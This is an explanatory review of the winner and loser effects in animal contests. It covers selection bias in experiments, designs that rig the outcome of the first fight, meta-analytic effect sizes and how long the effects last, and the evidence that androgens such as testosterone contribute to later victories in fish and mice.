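# The winner effect: how victories lead to further dominance behaviour

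## What is the winner effect, and how is it told apart from winners simply being better?

The winner effect is a rise in an animal's chance of winning a contest because it has already won one against a different opponent. Its counterpart, the loser effect, is a fall in that chance after a defeat. Biologists have reported one or both in fish, insects, arachnids, crustaceans, reptiles and mammals, mostly in fights between males of the same species. Many animals live in a dominance hierarchy, a stable pattern within a group of who yields to whom, and those near the top tend to get first access to food and mates. If one victory makes the next more likely, an animal's rank may depend on both its strength and its luck in early fights.

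Research on the winner effect goes back to the 1940s, when Ginsburg and Allee (1942) published experiments on dominance in inbred mice and Seward (1945, 1946) published work on rats. Smith and Dukas (2024), in *Winner and Loser Effects and Social Rank in Humans*, recount that students of animal behaviour at the time noticed that beaten animals were less eager to fight again, while winners readily displayed their strength and often deterred challengers. These early experiments did not adequately test the winner effect as biologists now define it. Lehner, Rutte and Taborsky (2011), in *Rats Benefit from Winner and Loser Effects*, list some of the reasons: the opponents had fought before, some of the mice were familiar with their opponents or closely related to them, and the experimenters treated non-independent tests as independent.

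### Winning again, fighting harder, looking for fights

The strict definition of the winner effect requires a new opponent because the first fight can affect the loser too. If the loser recognises its rival in a rematch and gives way, the earlier winner will win again even if its first victory had no effect on it.

Some researchers use the term more loosely, to mean that earlier winners tend to behave aggressively and earlier losers tend to submit. In their review, Smith and Dukas go further and count every trait that changes after a win or a loss. This broad definition suits their question of how success and failure shape human behaviour well beyond fights. But it also means that a change in posture or mood can count as evidence for the winner effect when nobody measured who won the next contest.

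After a victory, an animal may win again, escalate (fight sooner, longer or harder than before), or show contest-seeking (enter contests it could have avoided). None of these implies the others. An animal can fight harder and still lose, or pick twice as many fights and win the same share of them. It can also win more often because its opponents give up sooner.

Rats that have won before can win again while fighting less overall. Lehner and colleagues compared 11 rats in their first contest with the same rats in a later contest against similar opponents, after each had won at least once. In the later contest the rats attacked sooner, making a median of two aggressive moves in the first two minutes, compared with none in the first contest. Over the full 45 minutes they were less aggressive than before, yet all 11 won. Whether this counts as escalation depends on whether it is measured by how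 soon the rats attacked or by how much they attacked in total.

Scientific American's *Cricket Fight Club* describes an experiment in which researchers matched first-round winners against each other, then did the same with the second-round winners. With five minutes' rest between bouts, third-round fights lasted longer than second-round ones. This design can't show whether winners tend to win again, because every fight between two winners has a loser, which fixes their success rate at 50%. Winning may not explain the escalation either, since every cricket in the third round had won twice and may have been unusually persistent from the start.

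Contest-seeking is the hardest of the three to observe. Two fish in a small tank cannot avoid each other, so an early attack there is better evidence of escalation than of contest-seeking. To measure contest-seeking, an experimenter has to give the animal a way out and count how often it doesn't take it. The closest measure in the classic literature is whether an animal starts a confrontation, and the clearer result there concerns losers. Hsu and Wolf, in *The winner and loser effect*, gave killifish randomly chosen wins and losses and found that losing made a fish less likely to start a confrontation, while winning appeared to affect other parts of the fight. A later review by Hsu, Earley and Wolf (2006), *Modulation of aggressive behaviour by fighting experience*, reports the same pattern across species, with defeat making animals less willing to engage at all and victory making them more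 willing to escalate. It also reports that experience matters less once a contest becomes physical. Many of the extra wins may therefore come in contests that end before serious fighting begins.

The outcome of one fight can still affect the next. Jackson (1991), in *Why Do Winners Keep Winning?*, proposed that repeated winning is a by-product of starting fights, because the animal that starts a fight usually wins it. If earlier winners start more fights, they will also win more, without fighting any better.

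### What a victory might change

In a real winner effect, the first win changes something about the winner. *Bayesian updating for self-assessment explains social dominance and winner–loser effects* (Perkes and Laskowski, 2025) distinguishes three possibilities. A win might change fighting ability itself, which biologists call resource-holding potential. This covers the traits, such as size and weapons, that decide fights apart from experience. A win might instead directly change the rules that govern behaviour, so that the animal attacks more readily. Or it might change self-assessment, the animal's own estimate of its fighting ability. With the rules unchanged, the animal would still invest most in the fights it expects to win, but it would expect to win more of them.

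The opponent may also respond to a change in the winner. *Combat behaviors predictive of fight outcome in Gromphadorhina portentosa*, a study of a large cockroach, describes both self-assessment and this "social-cue" idea, in which a recent winner gives off some signal that discourages rivals from committing to a fight.

The debate about what causes the winner effect involves two bodily processes, changes in androgen levels and reinforcement. Androgens are the group of hormones that includes testosterone, and their level can rise after a victory. Reinforcement makes a behaviour more likely when reward follows it, so if winning is rewarding, an animal may repeat whatever it did to win. Reinforcement is easy to confuse with a status motive, a drive that makes high rank rewarding in itself, apart from the food or mates that rank brings. An animal could learn to attack because attacks have earned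 it food, without having any interest in rank. The definition of the winner effect doesn't include any of these possible causes, so an experiment can establish the effect without showing what causes it.

### Why winners win again even when winning does nothing

All of these explanations assume that the effect exists. The simplest test for it is to stage fights and let the winners fight again, but this gives a false positive. Suppose 200 animals all face outside opponents of average ability. Half are strong and win 70% of their fights, and the other half are weak and win 30%. Experience has no effect on any of them.

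| | Strong | Weak | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals at the start | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Win the first fight | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Win the first and the second | 49 | 9 | 58 |
| Lose the first fight | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Lose the first, win the second | 21 | 21 | 42 |

If half the animals in a group are strong and always have a 70% chance of winning, while the other half are weak and always have a 30% chance, first-round winners will win 58% of their second fights (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) and first-round losers will win 42%. The first fight sorts the animals without changing them, so strong animals make up 70% of the winners and 30% of the losers. Of every 100 first-round winners, 58 win again, and 49 of those 58 are strong. These two-time winners then win about 64% of their third fights. A researcher who did not know about the sorting might report that the winner effect grows with each victory.

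In *Selecting dominants and subordinates at conflict outcome*, Bégin, Beaugrand and Zayan (1996) proved, and checked with a simulation, that an even chance is the wrong baseline for the second fight when researchers let animals sort themselves into winners and losers by fighting, a method known as self-selection. They calculated that earlier winners would have to beat earlier losers in more than 83% of contests before researchers could attribute the result to experience.

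A figure that high can arise if the better animal always wins. If A has beaten B and C has beaten D, six equally likely rankings of the four animals fit those results. D is better than A in only one of them (C, D, A, B, from best to worst), so A beats D five times in six, or 83% of the time. Against a newcomer, A wins two-thirds of the time, because it loses only if the newcomer is the best of A, B and the newcomer.

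### Rigging the first fight

To separate the winner effect from differences in ability, the experimenter decides at random which animals will win a first contest and which will lose, then chooses opponents to produce those results. Each group has roughly the same mix of strong and weak animals, so any later difference between the groups must come from what happened in that first contest.

Researchers can arrange the outcome of a fight in several ways. Smith and Dukas describe a 1989 experiment by Bakker and colleagues on sticklebacks, small fish whose males defend territories. The experimenters gave a male a win by putting another fish into his tank, or a loss by putting him into another male's tank. Each male then met an inexperienced fish of his own size in a tank new to both. The assigned winners won 65% of these fights, and the assigned losers lost all of theirs.

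In the second fight, the opponent should be inexperienced, or its own past wins and losses will affect the result. It should also match the test animal in size, because a large difference outweighs the effect of earlier fights. Beaugrand, Payette and Goulet (1996) found that in male green swordtails, a freshwater fish, a size gap of 20–30% eliminated any advantage from an earlier victory, and a gap of 10–20% reduced it. The interval between the two fights should be the same for every animal.

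Lehner and colleagues designed their rat experiment to meet these standards. They connected two cages with a tube and put a food pellet at the far end. Twelve wild-type rats, chosen at random, first faced laboratory rats of a strain known to fight poorly, and all twelve won. Twenty minutes later, each faced an unfamiliar wild-type rat of similar weight with no fighting experience. Eight won, one lost, and three contests had no clear winner. Ten other rats first lost to slightly heavier rats that had won before, and all ten lost again.

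The loser effect here is hard to dispute. The evidence for the winner effect is weaker, even though the study was well designed. Previous winners won eight of the nine decided contests, which is statistically significant (p = 0.04). But if the three undecided contests count as failures to win, they won eight of twelve, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in five.

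### Winners compared with what?

Random assignment shows that experience matters, but a comparison with animals that had no earlier fight is needed to tell whether winning, losing or both changed behaviour. Suppose that earlier winners win 60% of fights against a standard opponent and earlier losers win 40%. If animals with no earlier fight also win 40%, the whole gap is a winner effect. If they win 60%, the whole gap is a loser effect. If they win 50%, both effects contribute.

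In a 1987 experiment by Scholtens and van de Poll, summarised by Lehner and colleagues, albino rats that had lost showed hardly any aggression towards inexperienced partners, while rats that had won were no more aggressive than the inexperienced rats they met. A researcher who compared only winners with losers would have correctly found that the winners were more aggressive, but might have wrongly concluded that winning had made them so.

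The first randomised experiments on people have the same gap. In *Winner and loser effects in humans*, Smith and Dukas (2024) had 219 students play a shooting game against a computer opponent that they took for another student. The program made the first opponent easy for some and hard for others, then gave everyone a second opponent of moderate difficulty. Assigned winners did better in the second round than assigned losers, but the study had no comparison group that had neither won nor lost, so the winners may have improved, the losers may have got worse, or both. The researchers also reintroduced a little selection by dropping six players whose first result went against their assignment. Five of them had been assigned to lose but won, and removing them probably took some good players out of the losing group.

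One solution is a control group that is handled the same way but does not fight. Another is to test experienced animals against inexperienced ones of equal size. If experience has no effect, each should win 50% of the time, so previous winners that win more often show a winner effect, and previous losers that win less often show a loser effect. *Prior contest experience exerts a long-term influence on subsequent winner and loser effects* reports 480 killifish contests against control opponents. It treats the first threat display, the first attack and victory in contests that never escalated as distinct results, which also separates winning from fighting.

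Neither kind of control separates the effect of winning from the effect of having fought. To separate them, some experimenters have let fish attack their own reflections, so that the fish fight without winning or losing. Lehner and colleagues concede that exhaustion might also explain why losers lose again after only 20 minutes' rest, though it could hardly help a winner beat a fresh opponent.

### What rigging costs

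A rigged win may also affect an animal less than an earned one. Beaugrand and Goulet (2000), in *Distinguishing kinds of prior dominance and subordination experiences in male Green swordtail fish*, compared self-selected first fights with rigged ones. After self-selected fights, earlier winners beat earlier losers in most cases. After rigged fights, earlier winners and losers did equally well. Beaugrand and Goulet suggest that beating an equal has a stronger effect than beating a much weaker rival. That is plausible, but selection bias would produce the same pattern, because only the self-selected winners were better fighters to begin with. Selection bias less easily explains their other finding, that the fish from rigged contests were much more aggressive in the later encounter and fought for longer.

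Experimenters cannot rig contests in some species, because arranging a defeat requires knowing in advance which animal will win. For most tephritid fruit flies, nobody has found a trait that predicts this. *Contest experience enhances aggressive behaviour in a fly* gives that as its reason for using self-selection, and adds that the method is closer to how animals gain experience in nature. Both points are fair, but neither changes the arithmetic of the 200 animals.

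How much the bias has distorted published results is less certain. In *Winner and loser effects*, Yan, Smith and colleagues (2024) pooled 168 results and found no significant difference between estimates from self-selected and randomised experiments, though they still advise against self-selection. Overall, earlier winners won about two-thirds of later fights. Sorting animals by ability would alone produce that figure if the better animal always won, so the evidence for a winner effect has to come from the randomised experiments.

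## How large is the effect across species, and how long does it last?

On average, winning and losing appear to shift an animal's chances by about the same amount. The meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Yan and colleagues used a systematic search and covered six animal groups. It found that earlier winners won about two-thirds of their later fights, and earlier losers lost about two-thirds of theirs. Compared with an even chance, that is roughly one more win in every six fights after a victory and one fewer after a defeat.

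An earlier meta-analysis, *What sets the odds of winning and losing?* (Rutte, Taborsky and Brinkhof, 2006), found a much larger effect for losing than for winning. *The interplay between winner–loser effects and social rank in cooperatively breeding vertebrates* (Lerena, Antunes and Taborsky, 2021) reports that, in that analysis, a victory nearly doubled an animal's chance of winning its next contest, while a defeat made it more than five times lower.

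These multiples are easiest to understand as changes in odds. An animal with a 50% chance of winning has odds of 1 to 1. Doubling the odds gives 2 to 1, or a 67% chance, whereas doubling the probability would give 100%. Odds five times lower are 1 to 5, or a 17% chance. In these terms, the two analyses compare as follows.

| | Wins after a victory | Wins after a defeat |
|---|---|---|
| No effect of experience | 50% | 50% |
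| Rutte and colleagues | just under 67% | under 17% |
| Yan and colleagues | about 67% | about 33% |

The estimated winner effect hardly changed in 18 years, while the estimated loser effect shrank a great deal. It isn't clear why, but it may be because early studies in a field tend to report larger effects than later ones. Dochtermann, Sekhar and Nakagawa describe this pattern in ecology in *Ungeneralizable generalizations?*, though they say it may be weak. The mix of species studied may also have changed. Self-selection is a less likely explanation because it inflates both effects.

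### Lopsided and even results

Individual experiments can be consistent with either account. Smith and Dukas describe a stickleback experiment by Bakker and colleagues in which assigned winners had a 65% success rate, or odds of a little under 2 to 1, which is close to both averages. No assigned loser won, so the loser effect was as large as it could be.

When the experimenters rigged those first fights, only the winners fought at home, which may have contributed to the gap. In California mice, for example, a victory produces a winner effect only if it happens in the home cage.

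Lerena and colleagues found a split much closer to even in *Neolamprologus pulcher*, an African cichlid fish that lives in groups ranked by size. They aimed to test each of 18 fish four times, after a win and after a loss at both high and low rank. They arranged the win or loss by having the test fish compete for a shelter against an opponent 2–3 mm smaller or larger. An hour later, the test fish competed for a shelter against an inexperienced fish of its own size. Earlier winners won 16 of 24 contests (67%), and earlier losers lost 19 of 30 (63%). The earlier winners were also more likely to escalate and showed more open aggression. Rank did not change the size of either effect.

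Those percentages match the 2024 averages almost exactly, but they come from few contests. A fair coin would give 16 or more heads in 24 tosses about 8% of the time, so the winners' record against inexperienced fish is weak evidence by itself. The comparison between winners and losers is stronger evidence, but 18 of the 72 first contests went against the assigned outcome, and the researchers dropped those fish from the next test. This reintroduced some selection bias, though testing the same fish under several conditions limits it.

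To strengthen the effect, the researchers also let winners keep the shelter during the hour between contests and left losers without one. The result therefore reflects having or lacking a shelter as well as winning or losing a fight.

### Hours, days or a month

Most studies find that the effect of one contest fades quickly. *Winner–loser effects overrule aggressiveness during the early stages of contests between pigs* reports that in a range of insects, fish, reptiles, birds and rodents it disappeared between one hour and four days after the fight. Yi-Ting Lan and Yuying Hsu give several examples in *Prior contest experience exerts a long-term influence on subsequent winner and loser effects*. The effect of a win lasted less than three hours in sticklebacks and less than one hour in pumpkinseed sunfish. The effect of a loss usually lasted longer. In sticklebacks it began to fade only after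 six hours, and in copperheads, a venomous snake, it was undetectable by the seventh day.

The effects of losing may seem to last longer than those of winning partly because they are larger, which makes them easier to detect. Suppose an experimenter tests earlier winners or losers in 20 fights against inexperienced opponents, using the usual 5% significance threshold. The experiment will detect a winner effect only about 30% of the time if earlier winners have a two-thirds chance of winning each fight, but it will detect a loser effect about 90% of the time if earlier losers have a one-in-six chance. Even if both effects faded at the same rate, the winner effect would much sooner become too small to detect with 20 fights.

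The answer also depends on which behaviour the experimenter measures. In *Persistence of Winner and Loser Effects Depends on the Behaviour Measured*, Huang, Yang and Hsu (2011) gave mangrove killifish a win or a loss, then recorded several aspects of their later contests.

| What the researchers measured | Winner effect lasted | Loser effect lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Starting attacks | not detected | under 1 day |
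| Winning contests that did not escalate | under 1 day | 2–4 days |
| How often contests escalated | 2–4 days | 1–2 days |
| How long contests lasted | 2–4 days | not detected |

In killifish, a previous win had no detectable effect on which fish attacked first, but it did affect how long contests lasted. A previous loss had no detectable effect on contest length. Two days after a victory, a fish's contests were still more likely to escalate, although it no longer had a detectable advantage in those that ended without serious fighting. The common claim that losing has the longer effect rests largely on win rates, and Huang and colleagues conclude that win rates understate how long a victory influences a fish.

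By these measures, both effects were gone within four days. Yet Lan and Hsu detected the influence of a single contest in the same species a month later. They raised 960 fish in isolation so that they would know each one's fighting history. Two months before the final test, the fish fought in pairs of equal size, which sorted them into better and worse competitors. One month before the test, the researchers randomly assigned half of each group to win and half to lose, by matching them with much smaller or much larger opponents. The day before the test, they gave one fish in each final pair another win or loss and gave its opponent neither. Each pair then fought, making 480 contests in all.

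Pairs of fish that had both lost a month earlier took longer to display and to attack than pairs that had both won. Once a contest escalated, its length depended only on the fish's original competitive ability, not on the month-old result. This suggests that experience had changed their readiness to fight more than their strength.

Lan and Hsu think their method explains why they found an effect that earlier tests had missed. Those tests usually set a winner or a loser against an inexperienced fish. Lan and Hsu instead compared pairs of winners with pairs of losers, which gives a larger contrast because the two groups have had opposite experiences and both fish in each pair contribute to the difference. They also knew each fish's full fighting history, which removed a source of random variation.

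Their month-long result does not show whether an old win makes a fish more likely to beat a rival, because the two fish in each pair had either both won or both lost a month earlier. The experiment also had no group without a fight at that stage, so the winners may have become quicker to attack, or the losers slower.

### Newer fights and older ones

The month-old contest also changed how the fish responded to the newer one. In pairs that had both lost a month before, a win the previous day made a fish more likely to display first, attack first and win if the contest did not escalate. In pairs that had both won a month before, another win had no detectable effect on these, though a new loss still made a fish less likely to win if the contest did not escalate. A second victory may add little to the first, at least when the opponent has also won before.

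The fights from two months earlier had no such influence. Lan and Hsu suggest that those fights were too old to have an effect, or that the later fights had replaced their effect. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because the later fights always followed the older ones.

An earlier killifish experiment by Hsu and Wolf also found that recent fights mattered most. The latest contest affected every fighting behaviour they examined. The contest before it affected only whether a fish started a confrontation by attacking and whether the confrontation escalated, but escalation can be the most harmful part of a contest.

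Pigs are an exception to the usual range of a few hours or days. *Winner–loser effects overrule aggressiveness during the early stages of contests between pigs* reports that the effect of a first contest persisted after the animals had formed a new social group, which would have given them plenty of more recent social experience. The paper also notes that repeated defeats often have cumulative effects. Studies of single contests may therefore reveal little about an animal that loses to the same neighbours every day.

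### An effect that needs a rival

An experimenter can also miss an effect by testing the animal in the wrong situation. In *Does losing reduce the tendency to engage with rivals to reach mates?*, Zang, Chung and colleagues (2024) made male mosquitofish, a small freshwater species, into winners or losers by housing each with a smaller or a larger male for 24 hours. Each male could then reach females by swimming down a narrow corridor, past a cylinder that held a larger male, a juvenile or nothing.

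Winners were more likely than losers to leave the starting area and reach the females when the cylinder in the way held the larger male, but the two groups did not differ significantly when it held a juvenile or was empty. A general increase in activity or in interest in females would probably have shown up in all three situations, so the difference seems to lie in how the males responded to rivals. Zang and colleagues detected no decline in the effect between males tested immediately after the experience and males tested a week later.

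This experiment is closer to a test of contest-seeking than most on the winner effect, because a male could stay where he was. But the rival was inside a cylinder, so the test measured willingness to approach him and couldn't show who would have won a fight. It also compared winners with losers, so the whole difference could have come from losers becoming less willing to approach. The week-long duration is hard to compare with the few hours reported for sticklebacks and sunfish, because 24 hours with the same opponent is a much longer experience than one brief fight. For this reason, Lan and Hsu left out studies with prolonged or repeated training when they listed short-lived effects in other species.

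### Studies that found no winner effect

Some experiments find that losing affects later behaviour but winning doesn't. For example, Scholtens and van de Poll's 1987 experiment on albino rats found no effect of winning on aggression, but it didn't test whether winners were more likely to win again, which is the strict winner effect.

In *Winner and loser effects are modulated by hormonal states*, killifish that had won a contest were more aggressive in a later one against an opponent of equal size, but the increase in their chance of winning was not statistically significant. Other experiments have found that killifish do win more often after a victory, so the effect was probably too small for this test to distinguish from chance. The same study tested fish immediately, one day and seven days after their contest experience and found no significant change in how strongly it affected aggression,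 which fits poorly with the four-day limit that Huang and colleagues reported.

Null results in a species that has never shown a winner effect are harder to interpret. The effect might be absent, or the researchers might have tested too few animals, waited too long or measured the wrong behaviour. Publication bias, by contrast, makes pooled effects look larger than they are, because journals are more likely to publish significant findings, as Dochtermann and colleagues point out. Some experiments that found no winner effect were probably never published, and if so the true average is below two-thirds.

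### Which animals does the average describe?

A pooled average also depends on which animals researchers choose to study. Dochtermann and colleagues reanalysed 15 meta-analyses of animal behaviour, including the one by Yan and colleagues. Vertebrates make up about 5% of animal species but supplied 65% of the estimates. The researchers recalculated each average as if vertebrates had supplied 5% and invertebrates 95%, and found that the originals were off by about 35% on average. In 10 of 43 cases, the recalculation changed whether the result was statistically significant.

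The 35% figure should not be applied directly to the winner effect, because it is an average over many topics, from mate choice to animal personality, and the error can go in either direction. Also, 121 of Yan and colleagues' 168 estimates (72%) came from invertebrates, an unusually high share. Dochtermann and colleagues found that the distortion tends to be smaller when invertebrates are better represented.

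Suppose, using made-up figures, that vertebrate winners won 80% of their later fights and invertebrate winners won 60%. A simple average would be about 66% with the actual mix of estimates, and 61% if 5% of the estimates came from vertebrates. A large difference between the two groups would therefore change the average noticeably, but it would not remove the effect.

Reweighting cannot correct for uneven coverage within the invertebrates. Dochtermann and colleagues cite a survey of research on sexual selection and sexual conflict in which one genus of fruit flies accounted for more than a fifth of the work on insects. If research on fighting is similarly concentrated, a few convenient laboratory species represent a vast range of animals. Whether every species should count equally is also debatable, since many animals, such as sponges, never fight.

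The time between fights causes a similar problem. Because the effect usually fades, an average over such experiments depends partly on how long researchers chose to wait before the second contest. The wait was 20 minutes in the rat experiment by Lehner and colleagues, an hour in the cichlids and a day in the killifish. A winner may have a better than two-thirds chance of winning again if it meets its next rival within minutes, but its advantage may be gone after a week without a rival.

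## Do hormones released after a victory cause the next one?

Androgens often rise after a victory, so they are an obvious candidate for the cause of the winner effect. The idea grew out of the challenge hypothesis, which John Wingfield and colleagues proposed in 1990 to explain why androgen levels in male birds vary between seasons and species. Under this hypothesis, androgens are low outside the breeding season, rise to the level that breeding requires, and briefly peak above it when a rival challenges the male. *Challenge Hypothesis 2.0* (Goymann, Moore and Oliveira, 2019) says the hypothesis explains the variation mainly by competition between males and by how much they care for their young.

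In a related proposal, Mazur's biosocial model, androgens lead animals to seek status, and gaining status raises their androgens. *Androgen modulation of social decision-making mechanisms in the brain* (Oliveira and Oliveira, 2014) traces both ideas to the "winning hypothesis", a more specific claim that Oyegbile and Marler made in 2005. It holds that the brief rise in androgens after one contest changes the animal's chance of winning the next.

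The timing of the rise fits this claim. In California mice, testosterone peaks about 45 minutes after a male wins, far too late to affect the fight that caused it. Any function of the rise must therefore concern what the animal does afterwards. But the rise could have no function, or one unrelated to fighting.

The evidence for the challenge hypothesis is mixed. Oliveira and Oliveira report that the seasonal peaks did not reflect challenges from rivals, and that in some birds testosterone falls while a male is attacking an intruder. Aggression also does not always depend on androgens. Castrated male California mice are as aggressive as intact ones, and song sparrows defend territories in winter, when testosterone has no influence on their aggression. To find out whether the rise in testosterone after a win contributes to the next one, researchers have to block the rise, or produce it in animals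 that would not otherwise have it.

### Blocking androgens in tilapia

Oliveira, Silva and Canario (2009), in *Why do winners keep winning? Androgen mediation of winner but not loser effects*, staged fights between male Mozambique tilapia of equal size. Afterwards they gave some winners cyproterone acetate, a drug that blocks androgens, and gave some losers 11-ketotestosterone, the main androgen in fish. Two hours after the first fight, each fish met a male with no fighting experience.

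| | Won the second fight |
|---|---|
| Control winners | 88% |
| Winners with androgens blocked | 44% |
| Control losers | 13% |
| Losers given androgen | 19% |

The drug halved the winners' success rate to close to 50%, so the winner effect in this species seems to depend on androgens. The losers' success rate was 19% with extra androgen and 13% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that losers keep losing for some reason other than a shortage of androgens, so the winner and loser effects may have different causes. Oliveira (2009), in *Social behavior in context*, suggests serotonin as a cause of the loser effect, because this signalling chemical tends to inhibit aggression in vertebrates and rises in the brain after a defeat.

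The experimenters did not control who won the first fights, so the winners were probably better fighters to begin with. Ability alone could let them win up to 67% of their fights against newcomers. In *‘Winner effect’ without winning*, Dijkstra, Schaafsma and colleagues (2012) corrected for fighting ability and put the tilapia winner effect at 21 percentage points, the gap between 88% and 67%.

That correction makes the 44% harder to explain, because the fish that received the drug had also won their first fights. If the drug had removed only the effect of winning, they should still have won more than half of their second fights. Perhaps the drug made them worse fighters in general, or perhaps the sorting was weak and the result fell slightly below the expected rate by chance. Giving the drug to fish that had never fought would help separate these explanations.

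### What makes androgens rise

If androgens prepare an animal for its next fight, their levels should depend on the outcome of the last one, but if they support the fight in progress, their levels should rise whenever a fight escalates. Oliveira describes a test in tilapia that used mirrors, because a fight with a reflection has no winner. The males escalated their attacks on the mirror, yet their androgen levels did not rise. This also suggests that the rise after a real fight is not a by-product of exercise. Researchers found the same lack of response in Japanese quail.

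Oliveira concludes that androgens respond once the fish has assessed its own ability against its opponent's. But in other experiments from the same laboratory, androgens rose in tilapia that had not fought. They rose in males that watched through one-way glass as two others fought, and in males that met a receptive female. They also rose in response to a light, after eight trials in which the light had come shortly before an intruder. When the light and the intruder were two hours apart in training, androgens later fell sharply in response to the light. These results fit the idea that androgens rise when a male has reason to expect a challenge, and a victory is only one such reason.

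Higher androgen levels don't always make an animal more aggressive. In *Chemical diplomacy in male tilapia*, Saraiva, Keller-Costa and colleagues found that a signal in male urine raised androgen levels in the males that received it but made them less aggressive. Androgen levels after a fight are therefore a poor predictor of how the animal will behave in the next one.

### Separating the win from the hormone in mice

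Winning a fight is normally accompanied by a rise in testosterone. Fuxjager, Oyegbile and Marler (2011), in *Independent and Additive Contributions of Postvictory Testosterone and Social Experience*, separated the experience of winning from the hormone rise in male California mice, a territorial and monogamous species. They castrated 65 males and gave each one an implant that kept its testosterone at a normal adult level. A victory could then no longer trigger a burst of testosterone from the testes, so the researchers could choose which mice had one.

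The researchers randomly assigned the mice to four groups. On three successive days, mice in two of the groups won a resident-intruder test, in which the experimenter puts a stranger into an animal's home cage. The intruders were smaller and had lost before, so the residents nearly always won, and the researchers excluded the two residents that did not win all three times. The other mice were handled the same way but did not meet an intruder. Thirty minutes after each session, the researchers injected every mouse with saline or with testosterone at a dose that imitated the natural burst.

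The day after the last session, each mouse faced a new intruder that was about 3 grams heavier and had won a fight the day before. A mouse that had gained no advantage from its earlier experience was unlikely to win, so an improvement could be detected.

| | Testosterone injections | Saline injections |
|---|---|---|
| Three wins | 18 mice, highest share of wins | 14 mice, intermediate |
| Handling only | 17 mice, intermediate | 16 mice, lowest share of wins |

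Wins alone and testosterone alone each improved the mice's chances of winning, and mice that had both did better than mice that had only one. All the differences were statistically significant. Testosterone therefore contributes to the winner effect in this species but isn't its only cause, because wins helped even without a testosterone burst afterwards. The researchers call the two effects additive. The ranking of the groups shows that each works without the other, but it would be the same if the combined effect were somewhat larger or smaller than their sum.

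The two treatments also changed behaviour in different ways. Mice that received testosterone attacked sooner and more often than the controls. Wins alone had no measurable effect on how soon or how often mice attacked, but they made attacks more effective, with opponents retreating, freezing or jumping away more often per attack. Mice with both wins and testosterone won more often than mice with testosterone alone, yet the two groups did not differ on any measure of aggression, so something other than fighting harder must explain the extra victories. The researchers suggest scent, sound or the timing of attacks.

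The comparison group did not fight, so part of the benefit may have come from fighting rather than from winning. The mice also had a steady supply of testosterone from their implants, and winning may have made their brains more sensitive to it. The experiment rules out a burst of testosterone from the testes as the only cause, but androgens could still be involved in other ways.

### Home wins and away wins

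There is direct evidence that winning can change sensitivity to androgens. *What can animal research tell us about the link between androgens and social competition?* (Fuxjager, Trainor and Marler, 2017) reviews experiments in which California mice won three fights either in their home cages or in unfamiliar ones. Only the home winners became more likely to win later fights, and only they had a burst of testosterone after winning.

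Home wins also increased the number of cells with androgen receptors, the proteins through which testosterone acts, in two parts of the brain's reward system, the nucleus accumbens and the ventral tegmental area. Mice with more receptors in these regions tended to do better in territorial fights. Away wins increased receptors only in a third region, where the number of receptors was unrelated to winning. A home winner may therefore release more testosterone and also respond more strongly to it.

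The missing testosterone burst is probably not the only reason away wins failed to help. In the castration experiment, home wins produced a partial winner effect without any burst. If location mattered only through testosterone, away wins should have produced a partial effect too. The two experiments may have differed in their ability to detect a small effect, or a mouse may learn less from winning in a place it has no reason to defend.

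Males of a related species, the white-footed mouse, are promiscuous, and their testosterone does not rise after a fight. They show no significant winner effect unless an experimenter injects them with testosterone after each win, so the lack of a natural rise seems to explain the lack of an effect. This is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis that hormones released after a victory cause the next one, because the hypothesis predicts which of two similar species should show the effect and how to produce it in the other.

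The brain can also convert testosterone into oestrogen, which affects aggression in many animals. In California mice, drugs that prevent this conversion raised baseline aggression but did not stop aggression from increasing with experience. The effect of earlier fights therefore seems to depend on testosterone acting as an androgen.

### Testosterone as a reward

Testosterone might make an animal fight harder, but it could also work by being rewarding. Rodents give themselves testosterone when they can, and they come to prefer a place where they have received it. A mouse that gets a burst of testosterone after winning at home might become more attached to its home, and so more willing to defend it.

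In *Testosterone pulses paired with a location induce a place preference* (2022), Petric, Kalcounis-Rueppell and colleagues tested part of this idea in wild California mice. They caught paired males and gave each one three injections of either testosterone or saline at its nest within five nights. Over the next three nights, the males given testosterone spent 14% more time within two metres of the nest than those given saline. The bursts of testosterone last only minutes, so the change in behaviour outlasted the hormone by days. The testosterone-treated males' partners, which received no injections, spent about 15% less time there.

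The same treatment had the opposite result in another study. In *Are testosterone pulses a physiological mechanism for expanding activity beyond territories?*, Petric, Kalcounis-Rueppell and Marler (2024) injected males at the edge of their territories and expected them to spend more time guarding it. Instead, the males spent less time there and appeared to range beyond it. Their calls also became shorter, which is associated with aggression in the laboratory.

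The males at the boundary did not stay there after receiving testosterone, which suggests that the hormone does not simply make a place attractive. Its effect also depended on circumstances in the laboratory. Males with a partner came to prefer a chamber where they had received testosterone only if it was familiar, while sexually inexperienced males did so only if it was unfamiliar. Moving beyond the boundary could be a form of contest-seeking if it brought males into more contests, but the researchers did not measure how many fights the males had or whether they won. None of the males had just won a fight when they received the hormone.

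It is also uncertain whether testosterone makes fighting itself more attractive. Fuxjager, Trainor and Marler cite an experiment in which testosterone did not increase laboratory rats' motivation to fight. They suspect that an animal may need to have won before the hormone has this effect. That would fit the increase in receptors after home wins, but nobody had tested the explanation in the rats.

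### Winners whose hormones do not change

If a rise in androgens causes the winner effect, animals that show the effect should also show the rise. Mangrove killifish often show the effect without the rise. *Winner and loser effects are modulated by hormonal states* reports an experiment in which each of 270 fish was given three wins, three losses or no contests over three days. The researchers measured hormones by placing each fish in a beaker for an hour and analysing what it released into the water. The contests changed how the fish later behaved, but neither wins nor losses had a significant overall effect on testosterone, 11-ketotestosterone, oestrogen or the stress hormone cortisol.

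Even so, the killifish with more 11-ketotestosterone were more aggressive and won more often, whatever their experience. Fish with low levels of androgens or cortisol responded more strongly to recent contests, especially to defeats. So hormones seem to affect how a killifish fights and how strongly it responds to a past contest, but they do not seem to store the result of that contest.

The study could have missed a short hormone burst. The researchers took their first samples roughly an hour after the last of the three contests, and in California mice the natural burst lasts only about ten minutes. The contests were also short, with a median of under 40 seconds, because the smaller opponents fled almost at once. Such short contests may have been enough to change behaviour without triggering a hormonal response.

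The sex of the fish may matter too. Most mangrove killifish are self-fertilising hermaphrodites, and testicular tissue makes up less than a fifth of their reproductive organ. *Sexual phenotype drives variation in endocrine responses to social challenge* reports that contests raised 11-ketotestosterone in the rare males but not in hermaphrodites. The killifish results show that contests can change later behaviour without a detectable change in androgens, but not that androgens are unimportant in male animals.

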